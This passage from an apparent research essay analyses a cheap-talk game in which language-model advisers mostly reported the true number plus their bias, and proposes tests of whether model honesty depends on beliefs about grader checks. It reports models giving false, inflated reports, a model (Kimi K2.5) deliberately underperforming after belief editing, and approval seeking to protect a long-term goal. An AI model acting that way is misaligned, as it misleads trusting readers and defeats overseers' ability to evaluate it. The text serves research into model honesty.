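If the bias is 0.12 and the reader believes every message, the adviser does best to add 0.12 to the true number. A reader who expects this will subtract 0.12, which gives the adviser a reason to add more. Exact reports therefore can't be an equilibrium, but vague ones can. Suppose the adviser says only whether the number is below or above 0.26. The reader then picks the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 wants the reader to pick 0.38, which is 0.25 from either choice, so the two messages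 are equally good. The adviser prefers to say "below" when the number is lower than 0.26 and "above" when it is higher, so both messages are true.

A smaller bias allows more ranges, each longer than the one before by four times the bias. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the models did. The information score runs from 0, for a message that reveals nothing, to 1, for a message that reveals the number to within a twentieth of the scale.

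| Bias | Ranges in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages cover seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Hasani Balyani and colleagues left out an eighth, Llama 3.3 70B, because 16% of its messages broke the required format. The models' messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows.

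The messages were mostly false, although that result sounds like honesty. The models typically added their bias to the true number and reported the sum, so an adviser with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would report 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports followed this pattern almost exactly. A third of the prompts stressed accurate and honest communication, so even those prompts almost never produced the true number at that bias.

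A reader who knows the pattern can subtract the bias, as with the constant exaggeration that a confidence bonus adds under the Brier score. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with a statistical reader that had learned the pattern from many examples, and they conclude that the exaggeration gained the adviser nothing. But if the reader takes the number at face value, adding the bias gives the adviser exactly what it wants, unless the total exceeds 1. The results are therefore at least as consistent with a model that expects readers to trust it as with a model that has no inclination to strategise.

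When the prompt also gave the number of ranges in the equilibrium, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. So some models could produce the equilibrium with help, though perhaps by recalling a textbook formula. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true ranges more than 2% of the time.

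Being vague would also have increased the adviser's loss here, which is the squared distance between the reader's choice and the adviser's ideal. With a bias of 0.12, the loss averages 0.014 if the statistical reader recovers the true number and 0.050 in the two-range equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness would benefit the adviser, and they propose testing this next. That experiment should also vary how much the reader trusts the adviser. If the models stopped adding the bias when the prompt described a reader who would believe them, that would be much better evidence of honesty. The game also involved no training, so it tests how models respond to a stated payoff, not what they would learn from receiving it.

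### Testing honesty under uncertainty

A model whose honesty didn't depend on its grader would keep its promises equally often whatever it believed the grader wanted. Researchers could test this by extending Højmark and colleagues' method, teaching different copies of a model that the grader checks for honesty on 10%, 50% or 90% of tasks, or that nobody grades the work at all. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a model that maximised expected reward would break its promises if it believed the grader checked 10% of tasks, but keep them if it believed the grader checked 50%. An honest model would rarely break its promises, and its rate would be the same whatever it had been taught about grading.

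A flat rate could also mean that the model had ignored the documents. Adding a harmless preference to the same documents, such as a grader that likes single quotation marks, would test for this. If the model changed its quotation marks to suit the grader but kept its promises under every belief, then it had learned from the documents and its honesty didn't depend on its beliefs about the grader. Running the test before and after safety training would show whether that training makes honesty less conditional or only teaches the model that graders now check for honesty.

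It also matters why a model tries to please the grader. It might value approval in itself, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of follow-up questions from the same research team, suggests changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goal. If the model became less honest when it believed they had none, that would be evidence that it was seeking approval to protect that goal, which is the more worrying motive.

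Editing a model's beliefs can also give it beliefs the researchers didn't intend. The team tried to teach Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a test. Sometimes the model concluded that it had already unlearned them, and did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer smart enough to do well. Before trusting a result about honesty, researchers would need to ask each edited copy what it now believes, and compare its answers to a wide range of unrelated questions with the original model's.
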